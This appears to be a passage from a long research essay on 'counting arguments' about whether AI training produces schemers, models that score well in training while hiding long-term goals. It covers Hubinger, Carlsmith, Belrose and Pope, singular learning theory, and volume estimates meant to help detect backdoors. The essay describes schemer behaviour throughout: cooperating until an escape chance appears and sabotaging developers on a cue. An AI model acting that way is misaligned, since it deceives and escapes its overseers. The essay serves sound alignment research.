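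A schemer must also know what its developers want, but it can work this out from its world model while running, without storing it as an objective. This extra computation makes the schemer slower but doesn't lengthen its description. Hubinger accepts that a bias toward fast computation would favor aligned models, but he expects developers to move away from it because models trained with it generalize worse.

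Hubinger's argument moves from comparing the sizes of classes to comparing their simplest members. He says the simplest member is a good approximation when simpler models are more probable. But it can be badly wrong for a class with many equally simple members, as the 100,000 schemer goals in the worked example showed. Here the error would probably understate the schemers' share, so it doesn't undermine his conclusion.

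The assumption that the classes differ only in their objectives is more doubtful. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) points out that schemers have to reason about why high scores serve their goals and when to stop cooperating. This reasoning might need its own parameters, which would make the optimization procedure more complex for schemers than for aligned models.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy counting arguments

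Carlsmith compares four classes of model that could score highly in training. Suppose the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is a single run of the task. A "training saint" wants gold coins during the episode. A misgeneralized model wants something else that correlates with collecting them. A reward seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as to maximize the number of paperclips over all time, and scores well to get it later.

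The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so in that sense there are more schemers. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument is that SGD will therefore probably select one. He doesn't rely on this version. It makes most sense if SGD is equally likely to select each individual model, and he sees no good reason to assume that when the classes differ in ways that could affect training. In a footnote, he adds that the space of goals is poorly defined and seems infinite, so he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure, which is a rule for assigning sizes to sets. On a real computer the number of parameter settings is finite, so one could literally count those.

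Carlsmith illustrates the problem with restaurants. A city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know which cuisine they prefer, we might do better to spread our probability over cuisines than over restaurants.

In another example, there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the space of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome these odds, and Carlsmith suggests that a very large training run might have more than a million steps. But extra steps help only if something in training favors non-schemers, such as a small but consistent difference in performance. Carlsmith suspects that such a difference exists, because schemers have to spend effort deciding to play along and checking for chances to escape.

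Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals makes scheming more plausible but doesn't translate directly into a probability. Weighting every goal equally would make scheming almost certain, weighting his four classes equally would give it 25%, and weighting "schemer" and "non-schemer" equally would give it 50%.

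### How much simplicity is worth

Carlsmith also considers an argument from simplicity. Because so many goals lead to scheming, SGD can arrive at a very simple one, whereas the goals of other high-scoring models are more constrained. He warns that "simple" is ambiguous. It could refer to the length of a program (in Python, say) that carries out the network's algorithm, or to the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm. Some people use it to mean only "more probable in advance", in which case the argument merely repeats the counting argument. Carlsmith focuses on the number of parameters, because a network that needs fewer of them for its goal has more left for other work.

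Measured this way, the schemer's advantage looks tiny. Suppose that 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. But a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, so it saves only the difference between pointing at honesty and pointing at something simpler. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters for a goal of average complexity, or one part in 20 billion.

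Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects training. It is negligible if simpler goals help only by freeing up parameters. But Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that SGD selects models with a probability that depends on their simplicity. If each additional bit halves that probability, a 50-bit advantage means odds of 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1. In the Bayesian calculation used earlier, an average loss just 0.0035 higher over 10,000 examples would cancel even these odds.

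Hubinger similarly asks how many "bits underwater" we are in trying to avoid schemers. He thinks developers could probably make up ten bits, while 10,000 might require fundamentally different training methods. He doesn't know which number is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith also doubts the plausibility of the schemers that a strong preference for simplicity would produce. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen. One could reply that concepts that matter in training become simpler to adopt as goals, but then the intended goal would become simpler too, since it matters in training more than almost anything else.

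### The addition parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a case where we know the answer. A network learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

Trained networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen, but a strict counting argument would lead us to expect them to generalize badly. Training on 992 addition problems rules out every function that gets any of them wrong. About 10^430,096,561 functions remain, and nearly all of them give arbitrary answers to the other problems. By a standard approximation, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets at least half of the others right.

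Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. An inability to represent such functions therefore can't explain why networks generalize well. The researchers trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training images but got less than 53% of test images right, when guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close by in parameter space. Belrose and Pope also note that wider networks, which can represent more bad functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones.

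The parody is a convincing objection to giving every function equal probability, but not to weighting functions by their prior mass. In the earlier example of Valle Pérez and colleagues' network, about 268 million functions fit the training data, so equal weights would give the correct one a probability of about 1 in 268 million. But suppose the correct function has the highest prior mass, about 1 in 89. Training data can only rule out its competitors, so a randomly drawn network that fits the data would compute the correct function with a probability of at least 1 in 89.

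### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope say that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should assign equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die, we could give each of the six faces equal probability. But we could also give equal probability to every orientation in space, and then we would wrongly expect dice to come to rest on their corners. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

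*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, and ask how likely it is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer depends on how we draw the chord:

| How we choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
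| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats something as uniformly random, and the question doesn't determine which method to use. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares counting goals to measuring land on a Mercator map, where Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Describing a complicated mind by its goal is a kind of projection and may badly distort how common different kinds of mind are.

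The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, he says, we should apply the principle only to the explanatory one. If a network had the goal slot that goal realists imagine, we could assign equal probabilities to goals but not to behaviors. This would rule out the addition parody, which counts behaviors, but not the argument that counts schemers' goals. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but suspect that many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. As goal reductionists, they think it wouldn't help that argument anyway, because they don't accept that goals explain behavior.

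Huemer's rule seems to support neither count. A network's parameters explain both its behavior and any goal it has, so indifference would apply to parameters, if to anything. But we hardly need the principle of indifference in parameter space. Developers choose the distribution from which they draw a network's initial parameters, much as if someone had told us how to draw the chord, so prior mass is well defined. We are still uncertain how closely gradient descent follows this prior and which parameter settings belong to schemers.

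### Functions, algorithms or parameters?

In an online discussion of the essay, Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument he hadn't made. He said that counting functions was never sound and that one had to count algorithms instead. His talk had defined simplicity as the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down, but his answer there to the question about "model space" didn't quite match this later account.

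His example was a set of data points on a straight line. A network that memorizes the points can do anything elsewhere, so there seem to be more ways to memorize the data than to learn the line. But there are also a huge number of ways to implement the line, because we can add any comments or unused code to the shortest program for it.

To see how this changes the count, imagine writing a program by flipping a coin for every bit. A program that needs L particular bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), whatever bits follow. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 1,000 bits to list the training answers and 5,000 more to list answers to every other problem. There are 2^5,000 lookup tables that fit the training data, each with a probability of 2^(−6,000). Together they have a probability of

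2^5,000 × 2^(−6,000) = 2^(−1,000)

Allowing the tables to give any answer outside training doesn't raise their total probability, because each additional choice doubles their number and halves the probability of each one. If a general rule takes 100 bits, it is 2^900 times as probable as all the tables together. Counting programs this way correctly predicts that a learner will generalize.

Belrose was unpersuaded, objecting that the functions in the addition example form a well-defined finite set. Belrose also argued that a rule that makes short programs exponentially more probable is not indifferent, because it builds in a strong assumption about which programs are likely. Belrose saw no reason why facts about random computer programs should apply to neural networks trained by gradient descent, and denied that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements, beyond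 the network itself and the function it computes. If that denial is right, there are no algorithms to count. Whether trained networks have determinate algorithms is partly an empirical question, and a theory of random programs is not enough to settle it.

Hubinger and Belrose disagreed less about parameters than the tone of their exchange suggested. Hubinger said he was willing to run a counting argument over a network's actual parameter space, but thought researchers didn't understand that space well enough. Belrose replied that the correct version would use the distribution that sets the initial parameters, and so would no longer rely on indifference. The claim that more *parameter settings* scheme is empirical and could easily be false, even though it is easy to see why someone might think that more functions scheme.

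Belrose suggested making the argument with a neural network Gaussian process, which describes mathematically the functions that very wide networks with random parameters compute. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to connect such a low-level description to a property like deception. Neither produced such an argument. Belrose's objection therefore leaves Hubinger's conclusion without the necessary evidence, but it doesn't show that schemers have less mass.

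### Does generalization count against schemers?

Carlsmith replied to the addition parody by defending the hazy argument. He argued that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how neural networks behaved. Networks turned out not to overfit, but that doesn't show that this was a bad way to reason under uncertainty.

Carlsmith extended his restaurant example. Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob went golfing, though we might have guessed that he would go to a movie. We learn something about his taste in leisure from this, but Carlsmith doubts that it should change our guess about where he eats very much.

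The success of deep learning would be evidence against scheming if networks generalized well because of some bias that also made scheming less likely. Carlsmith asked what that bias could be. A bias toward simplicity might favor schemers, and a bias toward acting consistently in training and testing might not rule them out, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

In answer, Belrose and Pope briefly propose that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. This argument is better than the parody because it concerns which functions training favors. But even an honest model must sometimes respond very differently to similar inputs, and Belrose and Pope don't measure how much more abruptly a schemer's outputs would have to change.

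They also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could return the same answer to every unseen problem, which looks simpler than adding correctly, so SGD should prefer to overfit. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated rule doesn't seem simple. A critic could say the same of schemers, which also behave one way in training and another way later. But a schemer's single goal would produce both kinds of behavior, if networks can contain such goals.

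Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which quotes a draft of their essay at length, also says that the counting argument provides almost no evidence. Carlsmith had put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans and is trained with standard methods. Refuting the counting argument removes a reason to expect schemers, but a figure as low as 0.1% also requires positive evidence that training avoids them, which Belrose and Pope only sketch.

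### Later versions of the argument

In a later exchange about Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A program that contains "the goal is helpfulness" has to specify helpfulness, while one that stops at "the goal is" can take its goal from whatever random bits come next in the computer's memory. We can call the second program simpler, or we can count all the goals it might pick up.

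The coin-flipping calculation makes the equivalence exact. Suppose specifying the intended goal takes G bits, and scheming takes S more bits of machinery than honest behavior does. If any other string of G bits would serve as a schemer's goal, there are about 2^G schemers. Each is less probable than the aligned model by a factor of 2^S, so

odds of a schemer ≈ 2^(G − S) to 1

With G = 50 and S = 20, the odds are about a billion to one in favor of scheming. With G = 10 and S = 20, they are about 1,000 to one against it. Byrnes thinks S hardly matters for powerful AI, because such a system would already be capable of deception and long-term planning. But the ability to deceive would still have to be connected to a long-term goal, which might take additional machinery. G could also be small if the model's understanding of the world already includes what its developers want, as Carlsmith's estimate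 of what a pointer requires suggests.

A reviewer of the essay asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The reviewer also pointed to CoinRun, where agents trained on levels that occasionally put the coin somewhere new learned to seek the coin, even though countless strange policies would also fit those levels. Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme, so a misaligned goal reduces their reward in a way that it wouldn't reduce a schemer's.

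*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, takes the dispute beyond scheming. It compares counting arguments to a creationist argument that evolution could never have found useful proteins because almost all possible proteins are useless. That argument ignores natural selection and the tendency of useful proteins to resemble one another. Gyges finds the same error in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and traces it to Yudkowsky's earlier claims about the vast number of possible minds. Gyges argues that developers start from existing models and human-produced data rather than drawing minds at random.

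This is a good reason not to treat all possible minds as equally likely, but it doesn't show that the minds training can produce have the goals their developers intend. A schemer could also learn from human data and develop through small changes to an earlier model. Gyges accepts that AI could be dangerous and objects mainly to the claim that disaster is inevitable.

In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader applied the counting argument to parameter space, considering every possible setting of the weights in a quadrillion-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but the reader expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction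 would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution has readily produced legs. The reader at least counted the right kind of object, but gave every weight setting equal probability, including settings that training would never reach.

### What the arguments would need

Each argument requires different evidence depending on whether behavior or mechanism defines a goal:

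| Argument | If behavior defines the goal | If mechanism defines the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's count | The ways of misbehaving in deployment that schemers show have more total mass than the intended behavior | Networks have identifiable objectives, and settings with schemers' objectives have more total mass |
| Hubinger's simplest members | The simplest network with each kind of behavior represents the mass of them all | The world model and planner are equally complex in every class |
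| Carlsmith's strict argument | SGD is about equally likely to select each function, which the addition example refutes | SGD is about equally likely to select each goal |
| Carlsmith's hazy argument | No strong evidence that training disfavors the behavior of schemers | No strong evidence that training disfavors the reasoning schemers have to do |
| Belrose and Pope's parody, as evidence against schemers | The bias that prevents overfitting also disfavors behaving well in training and badly later | The bias that disfavors memorization also disfavors planning toward a hidden goal |

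Under the behavioral view, these arguments can compare schemers with aligned models only on inputs outside training. On deployment inputs, Hubinger's internally and corrigibly aligned models may count as one kind, because both do what the developers want. They would count as two if the developers changed their minds, because a model with the original objective built in would keep pursuing it, while a model with a pointer to what the developers want might follow the change.

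The behavioral class that contains a schemer may also contain networks with no long-term goal. One might have learned a simple rule to sabotage its developers whenever it sees a certain cue. If it acted just like a schemer on the chosen inputs, a behavioral comparison would add its mass to the schemer's. The total would then be more useful for predicting harm, but less useful for determining whether the harm would come from scheming.

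The mechanistic view treats these networks as having different goals, so a count of possible goals is useful only if researchers can say which parameter settings implement each one. Hubinger's division of a network into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective would let them do this if trained networks had those parts. If planning and goals are mixed together, as Belrose and Pope expect, changing the objective could also change the planner. A network's complexity would then no longer be the sum of the complexities of its parts, and the network with the simplest objective might not be the simplest network.

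## Whether the geometry of parameter space separates mechanisms with the same behavior

Counting mechanisms in parameter space requires a way to tell them apart there. Two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same loss, but small changes to the weights might do more damage to one than to the other. The setting that tolerates more changes has more near-perfect settings around it, and a learner that is sensitive to volume will favor it. Mechanism would then affect what training finds even among networks with identical outputs. The most detailed mathematical case for this comes from Murfet and Troiani, who studied Turing machines, where a table of instructions specifies the mechanism.

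### Turing machines that make reading errors

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of a state and a symbol, its table lists the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. Murfet and Troiani's main example, detectA, has to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It starts at the left end in the state "reject" and moves right each time it reads a B. If it reads an A, it enters the state "accept" and stays there.

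These tables are discrete, so Murfet and Troiani get a continuous space by replacing each entry with a probability distribution. For example, an "accept" entry might become "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. Ordinary machines are the corners of this space, where every probability is 0 or 1. The detectA machine has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, so its table has six rows. Each row has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the direction, so the space has 30 dimensions in total.

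A universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from a description of its table, runs these noisy versions. Whenever it consults an entry, it draws a fresh sample from that entry's distribution. It can therefore read the same entry correctly at one moment and wrongly at the next. Near a machine that always gives the right answer, the extra loss from such errors stays within constant factors of

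H = average over inputs of (probability of a wrong output)²

and the two have the same learning coefficient, λ.

### Which errors change the output

Murfet and Troiani define an error syndrome as the pattern of reading errors in a single run. For each kind of error i and each input x, they count the syndromes that contain only a single error of kind i and make the output wrong. This count is the influence function g_i(x). If errors of kind i have a tiny probability w_i, the probability of a wrong answer on x is about g_i(x) · w_i.

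They worked out all the influence functions for detectA when it runs for two steps on six short strings. Of the 30 possible errors, 24 never change the output on their own. The other six do:

| Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a blank in "reject" and enters "accept" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads A in "reject" and fails to accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
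| Reads A in "accept" and returns to "reject" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads B in "reject" and enters "accept" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads B in "reject" and stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads B in "reject" and moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A 2 means that the machine uses the entry at two points where this error would spoil the answer. The table also reflects how the program works. Failing to accept an A spoils the answer for BA, where the machine reaches the A only on its last step, but not for AB, where the machine is still on the A and can read it again.

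The influence functions determine how the loss curves around the machine. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature, has the entries

∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2 × average over inputs of g_i(x) · g_j(x)

The errors in the second and fifth rows both matter only on BA, where their product is 1 × 2. If the six strings are equally likely, their entry in the Hessian is 2 × 2/6, or 2/3. The error in the third row never affects the same string as another error, so its entries with the other errors are all zero. The Hessian therefore shows which parts of the program matter on the same inputs.

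Of the 30 influence functions, 24 are zero, and the last two rows of the table are multiples of the second. That leaves four linearly independent functions, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. If all 30 were linearly independent, the loss would curve upward in every direction and λ would be 15.

That figure somewhat overstates the machine's freedom. Along two of the flat directions, a fall in the probability of one error would have to offset a rise in another's, but the probability that must fall is already zero, so these directions lead outside the space of noisy machines, as Murfet and Troiani point out. Inside the space, all six errors in the table have to be rare, which makes λ at least 3. If only the other 24 errors can occur, they show that λ is at most 6. Combining the two groups puts λ for the whole machine between 3 and 9, still far below 15.

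### Error correction and branching

Error correction lowers λ. Suppose a program's answer depends on one entry, which it misreads with probability w. If it reads the entry once, H = w² and λ = ½. If it reads the entry three times and takes the majority, it fails only when at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. Then H is about 9w⁴ and λ = ¼. The two programs compute the same function. At a tolerance of 0.0001, w must be below 0.01 for the first program and below about 0.059 for the second, so the second has about six times the volume. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the ratio is about 58.

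Murfet and Troiani prove a general version. If only k kinds of error can occur and the machine can correct any C of them, then

λ ≤ k / (2(C + 1))

With k = 1 and C = 1, this gives the majority vote's value of ¼. The result has to exclude some errors because no machine in this setup can correct an error in the last state it writes. The instructions that carry out the correction can also go wrong. Adding error correction therefore doesn't necessarily lower λ for the whole program.

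A low λ can also come from a short program. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) proved that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the rows that the shortest solution uses. The entries in the other rows can take any values. For example, a parameter space that allows ten symbols and ten states has 2,000 dimensions, and a machine with no degeneracy would have λ = 1,000. A program that uses only three symbols and two states needs six rows of 20 parameters each, so its λ is at most 60.

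Simplicity as measured by λ therefore depends on both description length and robustness. The majority vote takes more instructions to describe than a single reading, but it can have a lower λ. Arguments that compare the length of a schemer's goal with that of an aligned model's goal leave out robustness.

Branching in a program produces blocks of zeros in the Hessian. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two kinds and then handles each kind with separate instructions. An error in one branch can't affect inputs that go to the other. If two errors are in different branches, then on any given input at least one of their influence functions is zero, so the Hessian entry for that pair is zero.

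This only works if the inputs used to calculate the loss reach every branch of the program. If a program has one branch for training and another that runs only in deployment, errors in the deployment branch don't affect the loss on training inputs. All the directions that change only that branch are therefore flat, whether the branch is helpful or harmful. Geometry measured on training inputs could show that the branch is idle, but not what it would do if it ran. A schemer that reasons about its long-term goal during training is a different case, because errors in that reasoning could change its training behavior.

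### Can a Bayesian learner tell two programs apart?

The free energy formula implies that when two machines compute the same function, a Bayesian learner with enough data favors the one with the lower λ. Ignoring constants, the odds favoring the majority vote over the single reading are about n^¼ after n examples, or 10 to 1 after 10,000.

Murfet and Troiani call the resulting philosophy structural Bayesianism. It holds that the usual Bayesian rules for choosing between models already take a model's internal structure into account, so the posterior favors programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". This challenges the assumption that only the function matters in Bayesian learning, but probabilities can still be added up by behavior, because the total for a function includes every program that computes it.

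A machine's response to errors provably controls the geometry around it, but there is less evidence that this geometry separates actual machines with the same behavior. None of Murfet and Troiani's worked examples gives two complete machines with the same function and different values of λ. They compare detectA with another machine for the same task, which erases the symbols it reads and moves left after accepting, but they consider only one error, failing to accept an A. For that error, the two machines have identical influence functions, and both have H of about w²/6 and λ of ½. Different mechanisms can therefore have the same geometry, at least in one direction.

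Matching geometry is therefore weak evidence of matching mechanisms. A single number such as λ is weaker evidence still, since it summarizes the whole neighborhood. λ is also hard to measure precisely. Clift and colleagues estimated it for the detectA problem by sampling from the posterior, and got values from about 3.2 to 8.1 depending on the maximum string length and the sampling settings. For one group of four settings, the standard deviations ranged from about 1 to 3.5. The estimates are clearly below 15, but they vary too much to reveal a difference of a unit or so between two programs. They also describe the parameter space as a whole rather than the neighborhood of one machine.

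### Does the geometry belong to the program?

Murfet and Troiani say that a Turing machine has no single geometry, because the geometry depends on which universal machine runs the code. They imagine a universal machine that, when it recognizes a certain part of a program, skips the computation and takes the answer from a built-in lookup table. Any structure inside the skipped part then disappears from the geometry. They conclude that internal structure is a property of the process that executes the table of instructions, not of the table alone.

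The geometry can depend on the choice of universal machine, even among machines that don't cheat. Program length also depends on the choice of programming language, but a theorem limits how much that choice can matter. Murfet and Troiani know of no such theorem for the geometry. Their results also depend on how they make the programs continuous. They use linear logic, a formal system that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption, to work out how uncertainty about an instruction spreads through a run. They expect that with most other methods, λ would still be related to program length but would have no deeper connection to how the program works.

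This dependence is less of a problem when comparing trained networks with the same architecture, because the architecture determines what the parameters are and how they affect the output, so nobody has to invent a way of introducing errors. However, the same algorithm might have a different λ in a different architecture. Also, the link between error syndromes and geometry is a theorem about noisy Turing machines, and Murfet and Troiani only hypothesize that something similar holds for neural networks.

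The available measurements of trained agents don't settle whether the geometry separates mechanisms with the same behavior. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese, and it went through policies, such as going to the corner and going to the cheese, that differed in behavior, regret and λ. The differences in λ show that the geometry can separate behaviors. The later fall in λ is more relevant because the policy hardly changed, so the geometry changed while behavior stayed nearly fixed. But the fall doesn't show what changed inside the network. The agent might have switched to another mechanism or found a more robust version of the same one.

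Researchers could compare tied goals directly by putting the cheese in the corner in every episode, so that both policies have zero regret, and estimating λ for networks that follow each policy. This would help predict which goal training favors, but it would not test whether geometry separates mechanisms with the same behavior, because the two policies would still act differently if the cheese were somewhere else.

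### Paths between networks with the same function

Even if different mechanisms have different geometry, the regions around them might not have clear boundaries. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that compute

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A network is reducible if fewer neurons could compute the same function. This happens, for instance, when a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, or when two neurons have the same incoming weights and biases.

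In an irreducible network, the only ways to change the parameters without changing the function are to reorder the neurons and to flip the signs of all of a neuron's weights. With ten neurons, this gives about 3.7 billion settings with the same function, each isolated from the others. Farrugia-Roberts proved that in a reducible network, a path of finitely many straight segments connects any two settings with the same function, and the function stays the same along the whole path. If the function needs at most half the neurons, seven segments are always enough.

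For example, suppose a two-neuron network computes 2 tanh(x) with all biases zero. At the start, the first neuron computes the whole function and the second contributes nothing.

| Point on the path | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| End of first segment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle of second segment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End of second segment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End of third segment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

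The first segment gives the second neuron the right incoming weight while its outgoing weight is still zero. The second segment gradually transfers the outgoing weight from the first neuron to the second, and the third clears the first neuron's incoming weight. The neurons end up with their roles swapped, and the output stays 2 tanh(x) throughout.

A line separating "the first neuron computes the function" from "the second neuron does" would have to fall somewhere in the second segment. The outputs give no reason to prefer one place over another, and neither does λ, which is 5/2 at every point on the path if the training inputs are varied enough. Most people would say that the two ends use the same mechanism, so we should want no boundary here.

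A path that joins two different algorithms would be a harder case, but Farrugia-Roberts's theorem doesn't provide one. In these small networks, once we remove the spare neurons, the function determines everything except the order and signs of the remaining neurons, so networks with the same function have essentially the same mechanism. Deeper networks can have other kinds of redundancy, which Farrugia-Roberts urges researchers to catalogue. If a path of equivalent networks ran from one algorithm to another, neither the outputs nor gaps in parameter space would show where the first algorithm ended. A mechanist would need some other criterion, such as how each network responds when researchers disable its parts.

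Gaps between regions don't reliably indicate different mechanisms either. The 3.7 billion settings of the irreducible network are all isolated, but they differ only in the labels and signs of their neurons, so a rule that treated each region as a separate mechanism would count the same one billions of times.

Exactly reducible networks have zero volume in parameter space, so drawing parameters at random would almost never produce one. They may still matter, because training doesn't draw parameters at random and could favor networks with redundant parts. A network close to a reducible one also has paths along which its function barely changes. Researchers don't yet know how often training leads to such networks.

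### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Since λ describes only how volume shrinks, another approach is to estimate the volume itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* defines loss neighborhoods around a trained network, whose members have a low loss on a dataset, as well as the KL neighborhoods described earlier. The experiments use KL neighborhoods, which impose a stricter condition on behavior.

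The method starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the outputs become too different. In two dimensions, the area of the neighborhood is π times the average of r². In n dimensions, the volume is a constant times the average of rⁿ.

This average is extremely hard to estimate when there are many parameters. In Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million parameters, if r is 1% longer in one direction than in another, rⁿ is about 10^134,000 times larger. Rare, long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume. A random sample will almost certainly miss them, so the simple estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

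To reduce the error, the researchers sample more often in directions that seem flat, then correct for having favored them. They identify these directions from information that the Adam optimizer, a common version of gradient descent, already stores. The estimate is right on average and can't be negative, so it has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding ten times the true volume. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is therefore usually better.

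The estimate for Pythia 31M, 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, works out to about 39 bits of information per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits a computer can use to store each one. Either the estimated volume is still too low, or training moved many weights to values that were very improbable at the start. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

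Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the absolute figures. The researchers trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images, much as in the experiment that Belrose and Pope cite against counting arguments. Both classifiers did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalized worse.

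By the end of training, the poisoned classifier had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction for flat directions. Its volume had been larger until around 30,000 training steps, when the losses on the poison images and on ordinary validation images also diverged sharply from each other. The researchers think the poison slowed learning at first and later made the network store a more complex function.

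The difference in volume also appeared when the researchers used only ordinary training images, on which the two classifiers behaved indistinguishably. This is the most encouraging result for finding a schemer before it acts, because the researchers detected a hidden difference without the inputs that would expose it. They hope these estimates will eventually help detect scheming or backdoors (hidden responses to particular triggers).

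But the two classifiers compute different functions, as their errors on new images show. The experiment usefully separates networks that agree on the training inputs, but it doesn't separate mechanisms that agree on every input. It also relies on poorly generalizing networks being complex. A schemer could generalize competently while pursuing the wrong goal, and the experiment gives no reason to expect its local volume to be unusually small.

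The method covers only part of the behavioral class, because it counts a setting only if the straight line to it from the trained network stays inside the neighborhood. In the example of the two neurons that swapped roles, halfway between the first and last settings both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1 and an incoming weight of ½, so the network computes 2 tanh(x/2). For x = 2, this gives 1.52 instead of 1.93. With a strict enough tolerance, the last setting is therefore outside the first one's neighborhood, although it computes exactly the same function and a path of equivalent networks leads to it.

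Reordering neurons produces an enormous number of such distant copies. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, notes that a hidden layer of d neurons has d! orderings, so we could keep only one part in d! of parameter space without losing any functions. For 1,000 neurons, d! is about 10^2,568. Omitting these copies still makes little difference, because a hundred such layers would change Pythia 31M's exponent of 360 million by less than 0.1%. Two networks of the same design with no duplicate neurons have the same number of reordered copies, so this number cancels when we compare them.

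A more serious omission is that the estimate leaves out networks that reach the same behavior in a different way. These could lie anywhere in parameter space, and measurements around one trained network can't show how many there are or how much volume they occupy. The estimate therefore covers only part of the total volume that the behavioral view needs. It also doesn't quite match what the mechanistic view needs, because a KL neighborhood includes any nearby parameter setting with similar outputs and so could contain more than one mechanism.

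## Whether a network has one identifiable mechanism

The mechanistic view works only if each network has a definite mechanism. Belrose argued that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs. If he is right, a class such as "networks that plan toward the coin" has no definite members, and its volume is undefined. Researchers have tested whether a network has a single identifiable mechanism by counting how many explanations of it pass the standard tests.

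### Two algorithms in four neurons

A small example shows how several explanations can fit. A network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is on. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. The network has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(A − B)
h₂ = ReLU(B − A)
h₃ = ReLU(A + B)
h₄ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

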